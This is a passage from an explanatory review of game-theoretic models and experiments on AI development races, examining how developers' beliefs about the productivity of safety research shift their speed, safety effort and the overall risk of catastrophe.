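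The explanation uses a curve that shows the highest performance available at each level of safety. The breakthrough shifts the curve, so a firm that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But the firm and its rivals can now also gain more performance for a given amount of risk. They move along the new curve towards higher performance, which can wipe out the whole safety gain. Total risk can even end up higher than before, but only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and the contest follows a particular formula. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice.

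Firms can't respond by speeding up if they are already at a "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety improvements then always reduce risk. Oddly, a small breakthrough may help most when firms care little about safety, because those firms are already going as fast as they can. Firms that have been holding back have room to speed up, so only a large breakthrough is sure to make them safer.

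### When safety work is a reason to wait

None of these models includes time. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that extra time is valuable only if the safety research done in that time improves protection. Believing that safety work is productive could therefore be a reason to go slower.

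Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find such an effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow with the distance above the threshold. Each firm's profit rises by a for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, b, for each unit of its rival's.

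"Racing" means that both firms always go at full speed. "Pacing" means that two firms level with each other at the threshold advance together at speed g and stay out of danger. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait. To compare racing with pacing, Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger of racing to a single number, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as attractive as it actually is. If strategies depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, there are three possibilities.

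- If the rate is below (1−g)(a−b), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps both firms pacing forever.
- If it is between (1−g)(a−b) and (1−g)·a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1−g)·a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

The factor 1−g is how much faster a racing firm moves than a pacing one. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the two firms get by racing together. The upper cutoff is the growth one firm gives up by slowing down alone while its rival races on. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because it makes pacing quicker. For example, suppose a = 2, b = 1, and the disaster rate above the threshold is always 0.3. At g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so racing is the only equilibrium. At g = 0.8, they are 0.2 and 0.4, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. At g = 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.2, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

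Faster safety progress also encourages racing, because racing firms get ahead of safety more slowly and so face less danger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the lower cost of pacing matters at least as much, provided that risk does not rise ever more steeply with the distance above the threshold. But fast safety progress doesn't guarantee restraint. If risk is proportional to the distance above the threshold and rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when g is almost 1.

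In this model, both firms know g and can see the threshold, so they have nothing to disagree about. A firm that overestimated g would think it gave up less speed by pacing, which should make it more willing to pace. But if it could not see the threshold and paced by its belief, it could still go too fast. For example, if it advanced at 0.6 while safety really advanced at 0.5, it would drift above the threshold and be in growing danger while believing it was safe.

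### What a month of delay is worth

In Gan's model of racing labs, which quantifies the value of waiting, labs usually go faster when safety research is more productive. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to use for capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. Safety knowledge builds up over time at a rate called the safety yield, and it reduces the danger of every later system. A lab that goes slower reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends more months exposed to the danger of its existing systems.

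Gan defines the value of a month as how much one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period. A racing lab slows down only if a month lowers the hazard by at least 0.083, or 8.3% a month in Gan's units. Of this threshold, 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize, 0.5 from a lab ignoring the harm it does to the others, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience.

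The value of waiting another month first rises and then falls as the yield of safety research grows. If the research achieves nothing, waiting has negative value because it only adds exposure. As the yield increases, each month removes a larger share of the danger ahead. But a high yield also leaves less danger ahead, so eventually another month can remove little. Safety effort also rises and then falls as the belief A_i grows, for much the same reason.

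In Gan's baseline, racing labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research. At that speed, the value of another month of delay is already close to its peak. A higher yield lowers that value, so labs speed up until another month of delay is again worth 8.3%. The following table shows Gan's results when the yield changes and all labs know it.

| Safety yield compared with baseline | Catastrophe risk if labs stayed at 50% research | Research share that racing labs choose | Catastrophe risk at that share |
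|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 95% (the upper limit) | 89.1% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 95% (the upper limit) | 44.0% |

A 25% higher yield from safety work would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed. But the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk ends up at 66%. Across the higher yields, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Forcing every lab to use 25% of its compute for safety work instead of 5% has a similar side effect. The labs put all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls to 53.6%.

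The top row is more surprising, because a yield 25% lower also makes the labs race harder, up to the limit. The value of a month then stays below 8.3% at every speed, so no lab thinks slowing down is worth the lost chance of winning. At half the baseline yield, Gan's search found no equilibrium in which all three labs make the same choice. Speed is therefore lowest somewhere in the middle of the table, where safety research is good enough to be worth waiting for but not so good that little danger is left.

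In the model of Jensen and colleagues, by contrast, a developer with little faith in safety work slows down. One reason is that the two models define payoffs differently. In Gan's model, a lab's payoff is its chance of survival multiplied by all the other terms, and research has no separate cost. A general fall in the chance of survival shrinks the payoff from every speed by the same proportion, so it doesn't make a lab less eager to race. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the developer bears the cost of speed whether or not the prize survives, so a prize that is likely to be lost is worth less effort.

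Pessimism about safety work may lead a lab that weighs each month of delay against its chance of winning to stop waiting altogether, but a lab that must meet a fixed limit on risk has to wait longer when safety work achieves less. In Gan's companion paper, a regulator caps the monthly danger, and the danger of the final system without new safety knowledge is about 57 times the cap. At the baseline productivity, a lab that put all its compute into safety research would need at least 17.2 months to bring the danger down to the cap. If safety research were half as productive, it would need about 34 months.

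### A real gain and an imagined one

Gan's table shows the effect of a real change in yield, whereas a mistaken belief changes only the speed. If all three labs wrongly believed that the yield was 25% higher, they would raise research to 61.3% of compute and expect a risk of 66%, but the actual risk would still depend on the baseline yield. At that yield, Gan reports a risk of 75.0% when research takes 50% of compute and 79.3% when it takes 75%, so the actual risk would fall between those figures. Putting 61.3% into Gan's equations gives about 77%. The mistaken belief therefore raises the risk by about 2 points, while a real 25% increase in yield would lower it by 9.

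A false belief that the yield was 25% lower would do more harm. The labs would move to 95% research, raising the true risk to 81.4%, which is less than the 89% they would expect. In this calibration, an error of 25% in either direction makes the race faster and more dangerous than a correct belief would.

These figures depend heavily on the baseline. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs would spend 50% on research, and took the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from a measurement. If the baseline were further from the point where a month is most valuable, one of the two errors could slow the race down. The more robust finding is that an imagined gain brings extra speed without the protection that a real gain would provide.

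The same distinction holds in the other models. In Trager and co-authors' model, a false breakthrough would leave the curve where it was, and firms would move along it towards higher performance and more risk. If they were already at the performance boundary, the error would change nothing. In Trammell's one-lab model with k = 0, a real doubling of safety work leaves the chance of survival at 37%. If the lab only thinks safety work has doubled, it still doubles its capability, and the chance falls to e^(−2), or 13.5%.

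In the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers can change both their safety effort and their speed. The figures here use the parameters of the earlier table and assume that both developers share one belief about A. When A is 10 and both know it, the chance of disaster is 10.5%. If A doubles to 20, the chance would fall to 5.5% at unchanged efforts, but the developers go faster and spend less on safety, so it falls only to 7.3%. Their response cancels about a third of the reduction, which is close to Gan's range even though the models are quite different. If A is still 10 but both believe it is 20, they make the same choices as if it were 20, and the chance of disaster rises to 13.5%.

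Shared pessimism lowers the chance of disaster in Jensen and colleagues' model but raises it in Gan's. If both of Jensen and colleagues' developers wrongly believe that A is 5, each lowers its speed effort from 3.24 to 2.24 and raises its safety effort from 2.35 to 3.10, and the true chance of disaster falls from 10.5% to 7.8%. Gan's labs cannot make up for weak safety research by doing more of it, because their safety share is fixed. They can only wait, and their pessimism leads them to believe that waiting doesn't help.

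## How a rival that knows the belief responds

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer that knows its rival overestimates how productive safety work is expects the rival to go fast and take few precautions. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the developer speeds up to keep the less careful rival from winning. If either developer can cause one, it puts less into both speed and safety, because the rival may cause a disaster anyway.

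### The extra reason to win

For developer i facing developer j, the gain from winning in the speed formula, M, combines two motives:

M_i = σ_i + d·(σ_i − σ_j)

The first term is the value of the prize, allowing for the chance that developer i's own system destroys it. The second is the value of keeping the rival's system from winning, which is positive if developer i thinks its own system is safer. Developer i judges the safety of both systems by its own belief.

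Suppose the true A is 10 and developer 2 believes it is 100. The other parameters have their usual values (α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, B = 1, d = 1, r = 0.02). Developer 1 puts 3.24 units into speed and 2.35 into safety, which is what it would choose if both developers knew the truth. Developer 2 puts 5.26 into speed and only 0.70 into safety. Developer 1's gain from winning depends on its own belief as follows.

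| Developer 1's belief | Own system safe (σ_1) | Rival's system safe (σ_2) | Value of stopping the rival, d·(σ_1 − σ_2) | Gain from winning, M_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 64.6% | 0.164 | 0.974 |
| 10 (the truth) | 89.5% | 78.5% | 0.110 | 1.005 |
| 20 | 94.5% | 88.0% | 0.065 | 1.010 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 0.015 | 1.003 |

A more cautious developer values the prize less but has a stronger reason to stop the rival. With d = 1, these two effects nearly cancel out. If d were 10 and the efforts stayed the same, stopping the rival would be worth 1.64 to a developer with a belief of 5, twice as much as the prize.

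Extreme pessimism weakens the motive to stop the rival again. At these effort levels, the value of stopping the rival peaks at 0.21, at a belief of about 1.8. At a belief of 0.25, developer 1 thinks its own system has a 17.6% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 8.4% chance. Stopping the rival is then worth only 0.09, because developer 1 thinks a disaster is likely whoever wins.

The two developers also always agree on which system is safer. The safety odds are A multiplied by a factor that depends only on efforts, so changing A scales both developers' odds equally without reversing their order. They disagree only about the size of the gap. Developer 2, with its belief of 100, knows it is less careful but thinks the difference is 1.5 percentage points when it is really 11. It therefore puts its own gain from winning at 0.958, rather than the 0.675 it would calculate with the true A.

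### How large the response is

The next table gives full equilibria, in which each developer responds to the other. They come from solving Jensen and colleagues' equations numerically and are not results from their paper. The true A is 10, and developer 1 always knows this. Developer 2 believes A is 10 in some cases and 100 in others, and developer 1 knows which.

| Risk rule | Developer 2's belief | Developer 2's speed and safety efforts | Developer 1's speed effort | Developer 1's safety effort | Developer 1's chance of being safe |
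|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-only, d = 1 | 10 | 3.24 and 2.35 | 3.24 | 2.35 | 89.5% |
| Winner-only, d = 1 | 100 | 5.26 and 0.70 | 3.82 | 2.32 | 88.6% |
| Winner-only, d = 10 | 10 | 0.85 and 5.16 | 0.85 | 5.16 | 96.1% |
| Winner-only, d = 10 | 100 | 3.70 and 1.98 | 2.70 | 6.99 | 94.1% |
| Independent, d = 1 | 10 | 2.48 and 2.72 | 2.48 | 2.72 | 91.3% |
| Independent, d = 1 | 100 | 4.91 and 0.89 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 91.2% |

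Under winner-only risk with d = 1, developer 1 raises its speed effort by 18%, mostly because developer 2's system is less safe. If developer 2 went just as fast but kept its system as safe as before, developer 1 would choose a speed effort of only 3.30. The response is small unless developer 2 is badly wrong about A. If developer 2 believed that A was 20, developer 1 would raise its speed effort by about 5%.

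When the loss from a disaster is ten times the value of the prize, the response is far larger. Developer 1 starts out very cautious, with a speed effort of 0.85, and more than triples that effort when it learns that its rival believes A is 100. It also raises its safety effort from 5.16 to 6.99, but not enough to offset the extra speed, so its own system becomes less safe.

Developer 1's knowledge of its rival's belief raises the true chance of disaster only slightly. If developer 1 wrongly assumed that its rival shared its belief, it would keep its original efforts, and developer 2 would respond to those. The true chance of disaster would then be 16.5% at d = 1 and 8.4% at d = 10. When developer 1 knows its rival's belief, the figures are 16.8% and 9.2%. The difference is small because developer 1 hurries when it knows, which makes its own system less safe but also makes developer 1, the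 safer developer, more likely to win. At d = 10, its chance of winning rises from 35% to 46%.

### When carelessness spreads

Under independent risk, the rival's chance of being safe, σ_j, multiplies the whole benefit of developer i's efforts. Dividing the payoff by σ_j shows that a careless rival has the same effect on developer i's choices as a rise in the price of compute from r to r/σ_j. If developer i thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being safe, it behaves as if speed and safety both cost twice as much as they would against a perfectly safe rival.

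One developer's low safety effort therefore leads the other to lower its own. In the table, developer 1 cuts its safety effort by 16% when its rival overestimates A. A careful rival makes a developer's own precautions more worthwhile, so this differs from free-riding, in which a developer relaxes when its rival is careful.

Lower safety effort doesn't have to make developer 1's system more dangerous, because developer 1 also cuts its speed effort by 14%, and with θ = 1 a slower system is easier to secure. The system's chance of being safe therefore stays at about 91%, and the overall chance of disaster is 26.2% whether or not developer 1 knows about its rival's mistake.

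If speed doesn't affect safety (θ = 0), slowing down gives no such protection. Suppose both developers start in equilibrium with the correct belief, and the rival's chance of being safe then falls to 50% with no change in its speed. Developer 1's best response is to lower its safety effort from 2.11 to 1.31, and its own chance of causing a disaster rises from 6.4% to 8.0%.

### Developers that each trust themselves more

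Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, studies a race in which each developer thinks it is the safer one. Two players, such as the United States and China, decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to deploy pays a cost I and has a chance π of getting a safe system worth V. If the system isn't safe, both players lose D. In a winner-takes-all race, the leader and the follower expect

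L = π·V − (1−π)·D − I

F = −(1−π)·D

A player wants to deploy first if L is greater than F. Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from a disaster, so it cancels, and the player deploys once V exceeds I/π. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1−π)·D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. In this region, a player deploys despite expecting a loss, because it would expect a larger loss if its rival deployed first.

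Tan then lets a player believe that its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. The advantage of leading becomes

L − F = π_self·V − I + D·(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is what Tan calls the saviour premium. With V = 1 and I = 0, this is the same formula as M, with D in place of d. The premium lowers the value at which a player deploys to

(I − D·(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

For example, let I = 0.1, D = 1 and π = 0.8. If a player thinks both systems are equally safe, it deploys once V reaches 0.125, although it expects a loss until V reaches 0.375. If it gives its rival's system only a 75% chance of being safe, it deploys once V reaches 0.0625. If D then rises to 2, the threshold drops to zero. So when a player trusts its own system more than its rival's, it deploys earlier the worse a disaster would be. Tan concludes that the actors most worried about catastrophe may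 race the fastest.

The algebra supports this conclusion for a player that expects its rival to deploy at any moment. One of Tan's proofs has a sign error, but the suicide region still widens as D grows. The conclusion is less clear for a player that could safely wait. F is the payoff when the rival deploys now, with the safety research done so far. If both players waited, π would rise, since Tan assumes that it grows with research time. Tan says that the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the final deployment decision, and leaves the best time to deploy for later work.

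The trap is worst when both players think they are the safer one. Disagreement about a shared A can't cause this, because the developers in Jensen and colleagues' model agree on whose system is safer, so at most one of them has a positive saviour premium. For both to have one, each must think its own safety work is unusually good, which is a different kind of mistake. Tan takes the difference in trust as given and suggests that differences in safety investment could explain it. But if both players could see those investments and judged them the same way, they would again agree on who was safer.

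Players in Tan's model also can respond to danger only by changing when they deploy, because the rate of safety learning is fixed and the same for both. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer also has a reason to do more safety work when a disaster would be more harmful. Tan interprets public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as justifying speed by claiming greater safety competence, and cites them as evidence that this motive exists. The statements show that company leaders use the argument, but not how much faster it makes them go.

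### Known overconfidence in contests

In contest theory, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris study how players respond to a rival's known overconfidence. They use λ, which is above 1 for an overconfident player, to measure how much the player exaggerates the impact of its own effort. If n identical players are all overconfident, a further increase in λ lowers their efforts when λ is above n − 1 and raises them when λ is below n − 1. With two players, n − 1 is 1, so overconfidence always lowers effort. This happens because each player already thinks it will probably win.

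When impact and cost are both proportional to effort and the prize is worth 1, the first-order condition gives each player's effort as

λ(n−1) / (n−1+λ)²

Two accurate players spend 0.25 each, while two players with λ = 4 spend 0.16 each. In larger contests, overconfidence can instead push total spending above the value of the prize. For example, five players with λ = 4 spend 0.25 each, or 1.25 in total.

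Overconfidence also brings in more players. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that the number of entrants rises with λ, even where a higher λ makes each entrant spend more. In the proportional case, an entrant expects a payoff of (λ/(n−1+λ))². If potential entrants could get 0.05 by staying out, four accurate players would enter, but seven would enter if λ were 2. Each entrant spends 0.1875 in both cases, so total spending rises from 0.75 to 1.31, and each of the seven loses money on average.

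The relevant case here is a contest between an overconfident player and an accurate one that knows of the mistake. The two-player paper by Santos-Pinto and Sekeris shows that a player's best effort first rises and then falls as its rival's effort increases. When its rival works harder, a player that thinks it is ahead also works harder to stay ahead, while one that thinks it is behind reduces its effort. The best response is flat at the peak, where the two players seem equally strong, so an accurate player in an even contest reacts little to a small change in its rival's effort. In the proportional case, if player 1 has λ = 4 and player 2 is accurate, player 1 cuts its effort from 0.25 to 0.186, while player 2 cuts its own only to 0.245 and wins 57% of the time.

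A rival's response can be stronger when players decide whether to compete at all. In contests with more players, mildly overconfident players put in more effort than equally able players with accurate beliefs, and their presence can keep the accurate players out. Overconfident players who are less able but believe they are just as good always put in less effort.

A developer that overestimates A is complacent about disaster and usually goes faster, whereas an overconfident player in a two-player contest is complacent about winning and slows down. The accurate rival also has a different reason to respond, because it can lose only the prize in a contest but may also suffer a disaster in an AI race.

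The entry result may partly carry over. Developers in Jensen and colleagues' model cannot enter or leave the race, but the value of taking part can still be calculated. Suppose two developers share a belief of 5, 10 or 20 under winner-only risk with d = 1. Each expects a payoff of about 0.18, 0.23 or 0.28 from racing. A developer that stayed out would still be exposed to the other's mistakes, though it would think them less likely if its belief were high. If the other developer's efforts stayed the same, racing would beat staying out by 0.32, 0.34 or 0.35. Optimists therefore have slightly more reason to enter in this example.

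### Whether people respond to a known belief

These models all assume that players predict what a mistaken rival will do and adjust to it. *The role of self-confidence in teamwork* (Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto, 2024) tested this assumption in a laboratory experiment at the University of Lausanne with 240 participants, mostly students. The participants worked in pairs rather than competing, but the experiment still tests the assumption because each participant saw a partner's mistaken belief.

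Participants first took a general knowledge quiz. Their rank in a group of twelve set their ability multiplier, a number from 20 to 240 that raised the value of their later work. Some took an easy quiz, which tends to make people overrate themselves, and others took a hard one, which tends to make people underrate themselves. Participants never learned their own multiplier. They then did a computer task with a partner, in which they paid for each click that moved a tray to catch falling balls. The partners split the revenue equally, and each partner's catches made the other's more valuable. During the task, the screen showed each participant their partner's true multiplier next to what the partner believed it was.

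Participants' own beliefs clearly affected how many clicks they made. Those who took the easy quiz overestimated their rank by 1.2 places on average, and those who took the hard quiz underestimated it by about half a place. The easy-quiz group made 24.4 clicks per period, 21.1% more than the hard-quiz group's 20.1. Participants made 0.10 more clicks for each additional point by which they overestimated their own multiplier, or about two more clicks for each rank (20 points).

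Bruhin and colleagues found no evidence that people responded strategically to a partner's overconfidence. In theory, it should have raised their effort, because an overconfident partner works harder and so makes their own catches more valuable. The estimated effect was 0.009 clicks per point, with a standard error of 0.019, which is not distinguishable from zero.

The predicted response may have been tiny, so this result doesn't show that people don't respond. In the simple version of the model, where output is the square root of effort, the experiment's parameters make a partner's bias affect effort only one-twentieth as much as one's own. The predicted response would then be about 0.005 clicks per point, which the experiment could not distinguish from zero. Output in the actual ball-catching task may not follow a square root, so the true prediction could be larger.

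Participants did respond to their partner's true ability. When an analysis included both the partner's true multiplier and the one the partner believed in, the true multiplier was associated with 0.032 more clicks per point and the believed one with 0.001. In the model, the partner's effort depends on the believed multiplier, so the true one should add nothing. Participants seem to have noticed how good their partner was without working out how hard the partner would work given that belief. Jensen and colleagues assume that developers can work out a rival's effort from its belief. AI companies have more time and more at stake than students in a 90-minute session, so they may do it better.

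People can respond strongly to a rival's confidence when it is evidence of the rival's ability. In *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior* (Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven, 2013), participants took an IQ test and stated how confident they were of their score. Some then saw a possible opponent's stated confidence and decided whether to enter a tournament that the higher score would win. They were very likely to enter if their own stated confidence was higher than the opponent's, and very unlikely to if it was lower. Participants had private information about their own performance, so a confident opponent was more likely to be a strong one. But under open disagreement, a rival's belief carries no such information.

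The same experiment gives reason to doubt that rivals know each other's beliefs. Men overstated their confidence when that could scare off an opponent, and both men and women understated it when they stood to gain from an opponent entering. AI developers could have similar reasons to misstate their views on safety. Under winner-only risk, a developer benefits if its rival thinks it is careful, because the rival then has less reason to hurry. Rivals may therefore discount what a developer says about safety work and look at what it spends.

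### The two AI-race experiments

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* looks at how people respond to a rival's actions rather than its beliefs. Pairs of online participants played two companies in a technology race. In each round, each chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, but it could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

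The main analysis covered 338 participants from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The preregistered comparison, between 60% and 90%, found no significant difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict their choices.

The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor in the main analysis. After a round in which a participant had played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. But this analysis was exploratory, and some pairs may have been less cautious than others from the start. In a supplementary analysis with a separate baseline for each pair, the odds ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

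The effect of falling behind is also less general than the title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. But the published coefficients, added together, imply that participants who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead.

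The experiment didn't vary beliefs about the productivity of safety work. Both players read the same formula for the risk of a setback, had to pass a comprehension test and could see each other's accumulated risk, so they had no reason to disagree about what Safe play achieved. A setback harmed only the company that suffered it, which corresponds to d = 0, where a developer has no safety reason to stop a careless rival. Any response to the opponent's Unsafe play must therefore have had another cause, such as competition for the prize or a habit of copying.

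Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, human participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of choices differed from the human participants'.

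The models also responded to different information. Pham and colleagues fitted statistical models to predict each player's next move and measured how much each piece of information contributed to the prediction. The opponent's last move contributed 48% of the total for humans and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players contributed most, at 44%, and for two of the Gemini models it was the assigned level of risk.

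In races with three to five players, telling a model what character to play could reverse how it responded to its position. Without such instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When told to play an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

It is unclear how far these choices reflect an understanding of the race. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly. But it worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. A model that can't do these calculations can't respond to a rival as the theory assumes, even if its moves look reasonable.

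This experiment didn't vary beliefs about safety work either. The assigned characters differed in their tolerance for risk, or in whether they thought rival companies do better through restraint or at each other's expense. The formula linking Unsafe play to setbacks stayed the same. A direct test could give two players different estimates of how much Safe play reduces risk, show each player the other's estimate, and make a setback harm both. Changing only the opponent's estimate would then show whether players respond to what they know their opponent believes.

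## When the overestimator is safer and when it is not

A developer that overestimates the productivity of safety work usually ends up less safe than one that underestimates it. The exception is when both developers think a disaster is likely, because the overestimator still sees some point in precautions while the underestimator partly gives up on them. When two developers have equal chances of winning under winner-only risk, the overestimator does more safety work exactly when the two developers' perceived chances of disaster add up to more than one.

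"Safer" here refers to actual safety. The rule and numbers below follow from Jensen and colleagues' equations but don't appear in their paper.

### The sum-to-one rule

By the effort formula, two developers with the same chance of winning, the same disaster cost and the same price of compute put effort into safety in proportion to σ(1−σ), where σ is each one's perceived safety. Write σ_H for the overestimator and σ_L for the underestimator. The difference between their efforts is then proportional to

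σ_H(1−σ_H) − σ_L(1−σ_L) = (σ_H − σ_L) · (1 − σ_H − σ_L)

A higher belief always means higher perceived safety, so σ_H − σ_L is positive. The overestimator therefore does more safety work if σ_H + σ_L is less than one, which is the same as

(1−σ_H) + (1−σ_L) > 1

Each term is a developer's estimate, based on its own belief about how productive safety work is, of the chance that its system causes a disaster if it wins. The overestimator does more safety work if the two chances add up to more than 100%, and less if they add up to less. It therefore does more when both chances are above 50% and less when both are below. An overestimator that puts its own risk at 10% does more only if its rival puts its own risk above 90%.

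If the two developers have equal chances of winning, they have equal performance, because each developer's chance is its share of total performance. Their systems are then equally hard to secure, so the developer that does more safety work has the safer system.

The true A doesn't appear in the rule, because it determines how safe both systems are but not which one is safer.

A similar rule applies to confidence in contests. In the two-player contest of Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, player 1 works harder than player 2 only if its confidence factor λ_1 lies between two thresholds. If the players have the same abilities and costs, the thresholds, found by setting their efforts equal, are λ_2 and 1/λ_2. The more confident player then works harder exactly when λ_1·λ_2 is below 1, which means that at equal efforts the players' perceived chances of losing add up to more than one.

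For example, a player with λ = 0.5 puts its chance of losing at 67%. A rival with λ = 1.5 puts its own at 40% and works harder than the first player, while a rival with λ = 3 puts its own at 25% and works less hard. (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris exclude products below 1 from their general model to guarantee a single equilibrium, but say they can relax this for particular formulas.) By contrast, two players with correct beliefs and the same costs work equally hard in this contest, even if one is more able.

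### An easy case and a hard case

The earlier example, with K = 4, α = 1 and θ = 0, illustrates both parts of the rule. K is the value of being safe divided by the price of effort, and a developer's safety effort is √(K/A_i) − 1/A_i. The next table compares an easy case, where the true A is 4, with a hard case, where it is 0.5.

| True A | Belief A_i | Perceived chance of disaster | Safety effort | Actual safety |
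|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 12.5% | 0.44 | 64% |
| 4 | 4 (correct) | 25% | 0.75 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (correct) | 71% | 0.83 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 91% | 0.32 | 14% |

The underestimator is safer in the easy case, where the two perceived chances add up to 62.5%, and the overestimator is safer in the hard case, where they add up to 141%.

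Safety effort peaks when a developer believes A is 1, so that belief gives the safest system whether the true A is 4 or 0.5. The developer is underestimating A in the first case and overestimating it in the second.

Too much optimism reduces safety even in the hard case. When the true A is 0.5, a developer that believes A is anywhere between 0.5 and about 2.9 is safer than one with the correct belief. But a developer that believes A is 16 has an actual safety of only 18%, well below the 29% of a well-informed developer. It is still safer than a developer that believes A is 0.3, which has an actual safety of 14%. This follows from the rule, because 12.5% and 91% add up to slightly more than 100%.

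### A full equilibrium with one mistaken developer

These cases fix the chances of winning, but beliefs also affect speed. To let both developers choose speed and safety, take a true A of 10, with α = β = 1, θ = 0, B = 1, d = 0 and r = 0.05. Developer 1 knows the true A, and developer 2 may be wrong. In equilibrium,

(1 + s_i)² = 20 · q_i · A_i

q_1 / q_2 = σ_1 / σ_2

where s_i and σ_i are each developer's perceived safety odds and perceived safety. The upper equation is the effort formula, with 20 equal to 1/r. The lower one holds because each developer's speed effort is proportional to its own perceived safety.

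The equations are easy to solve by repeated substitution. Suppose developer 2 believes that A is 40. If the chances of winning were equal, developers 1 and 2 would estimate their own safety at 90% and 95%. Developer 2's chance of winning would then be 0.95/1.85, or 51.35%. Substituting that into the upper equation and repeating the calculation soon gives 51.4%.

| Developer 2's belief | Speed efforts (1 and 2) | Safety efforts (1 and 2) | Developer 2's chance of winning | Actual safety (1 and 2) | Overall actual safety |
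|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 4.50 and 4.50 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 50% | 90.0% and 90.0% | 0.900 |
| 40 | 4.49 and 4.75 | 0.89 and 0.48 | 51.4% | 89.9% and 82.8% | 0.862 |
| 2.5 | 4.50 and 3.95 | 0.93 and 1.53 | 46.8% | 90.3% and 93.9% | 0.920 |

If developer 2 overestimates A by a factor of four, it does about half as much safety work, and the chance of disaster rises from 10.0% to 13.8%. If it underestimates A by the same factor, it does 70% more safety work, and the chance falls to 8.0%. Developer 2's safety effort accounts for nearly all of both changes, while developer 1 hardly reacts.

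Both mistakes lower developer 2's expected payoff. Calculated with the true A, it falls from 0.180 to about 0.164 if developer 2 believes A is 40, and to about 0.165 if it believes A is 2.5. Developer 1's payoff falls to 0.168 when its rival is too optimistic but rises to 0.209 when its rival is too pessimistic. So pessimism makes the race safer here, but it hurts the pessimist and benefits its rival.

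### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other numbers the same. It shows the actual chance of disaster, with developer 2's chance of winning in brackets.

| Assumptions | Both correct | Developer 2 believes 40 | Developer 2 believes 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10.0% (50%) | 13.8% (51%) | 8.0% (47%) |
| θ = 1 | 16.7% (50%) | 23.6% (56%) | 12.6% (40%) |
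| d = 1 | 7.1% (50%) | 9.9% (49%) | 5.5% (52%) |
| Independent risk | 20.0% (50%) | 26.5% (56%) | 17.1% (38%) |

In every row, developer 2 is less safe than developer 1 if it overestimates A and safer if it underestimates A. When the true A is 10, safety work is productive enough that all of these examples are on the easy side.

**Unequal chances of winning.** A developer that is more likely to win has more reason to make its system safe. The comparison is then between each developer's q·σ(1−σ), and a large enough lead can outweigh overconfidence. In the running example, a developer that believes A is 40 does as much safety work as its well-informed rival once it has a 76% chance of winning. Its speed effort would have to be about 2.8 times as productive as its rival's to give it that chance. The belief alone gives it a lead of less than three percentage points.

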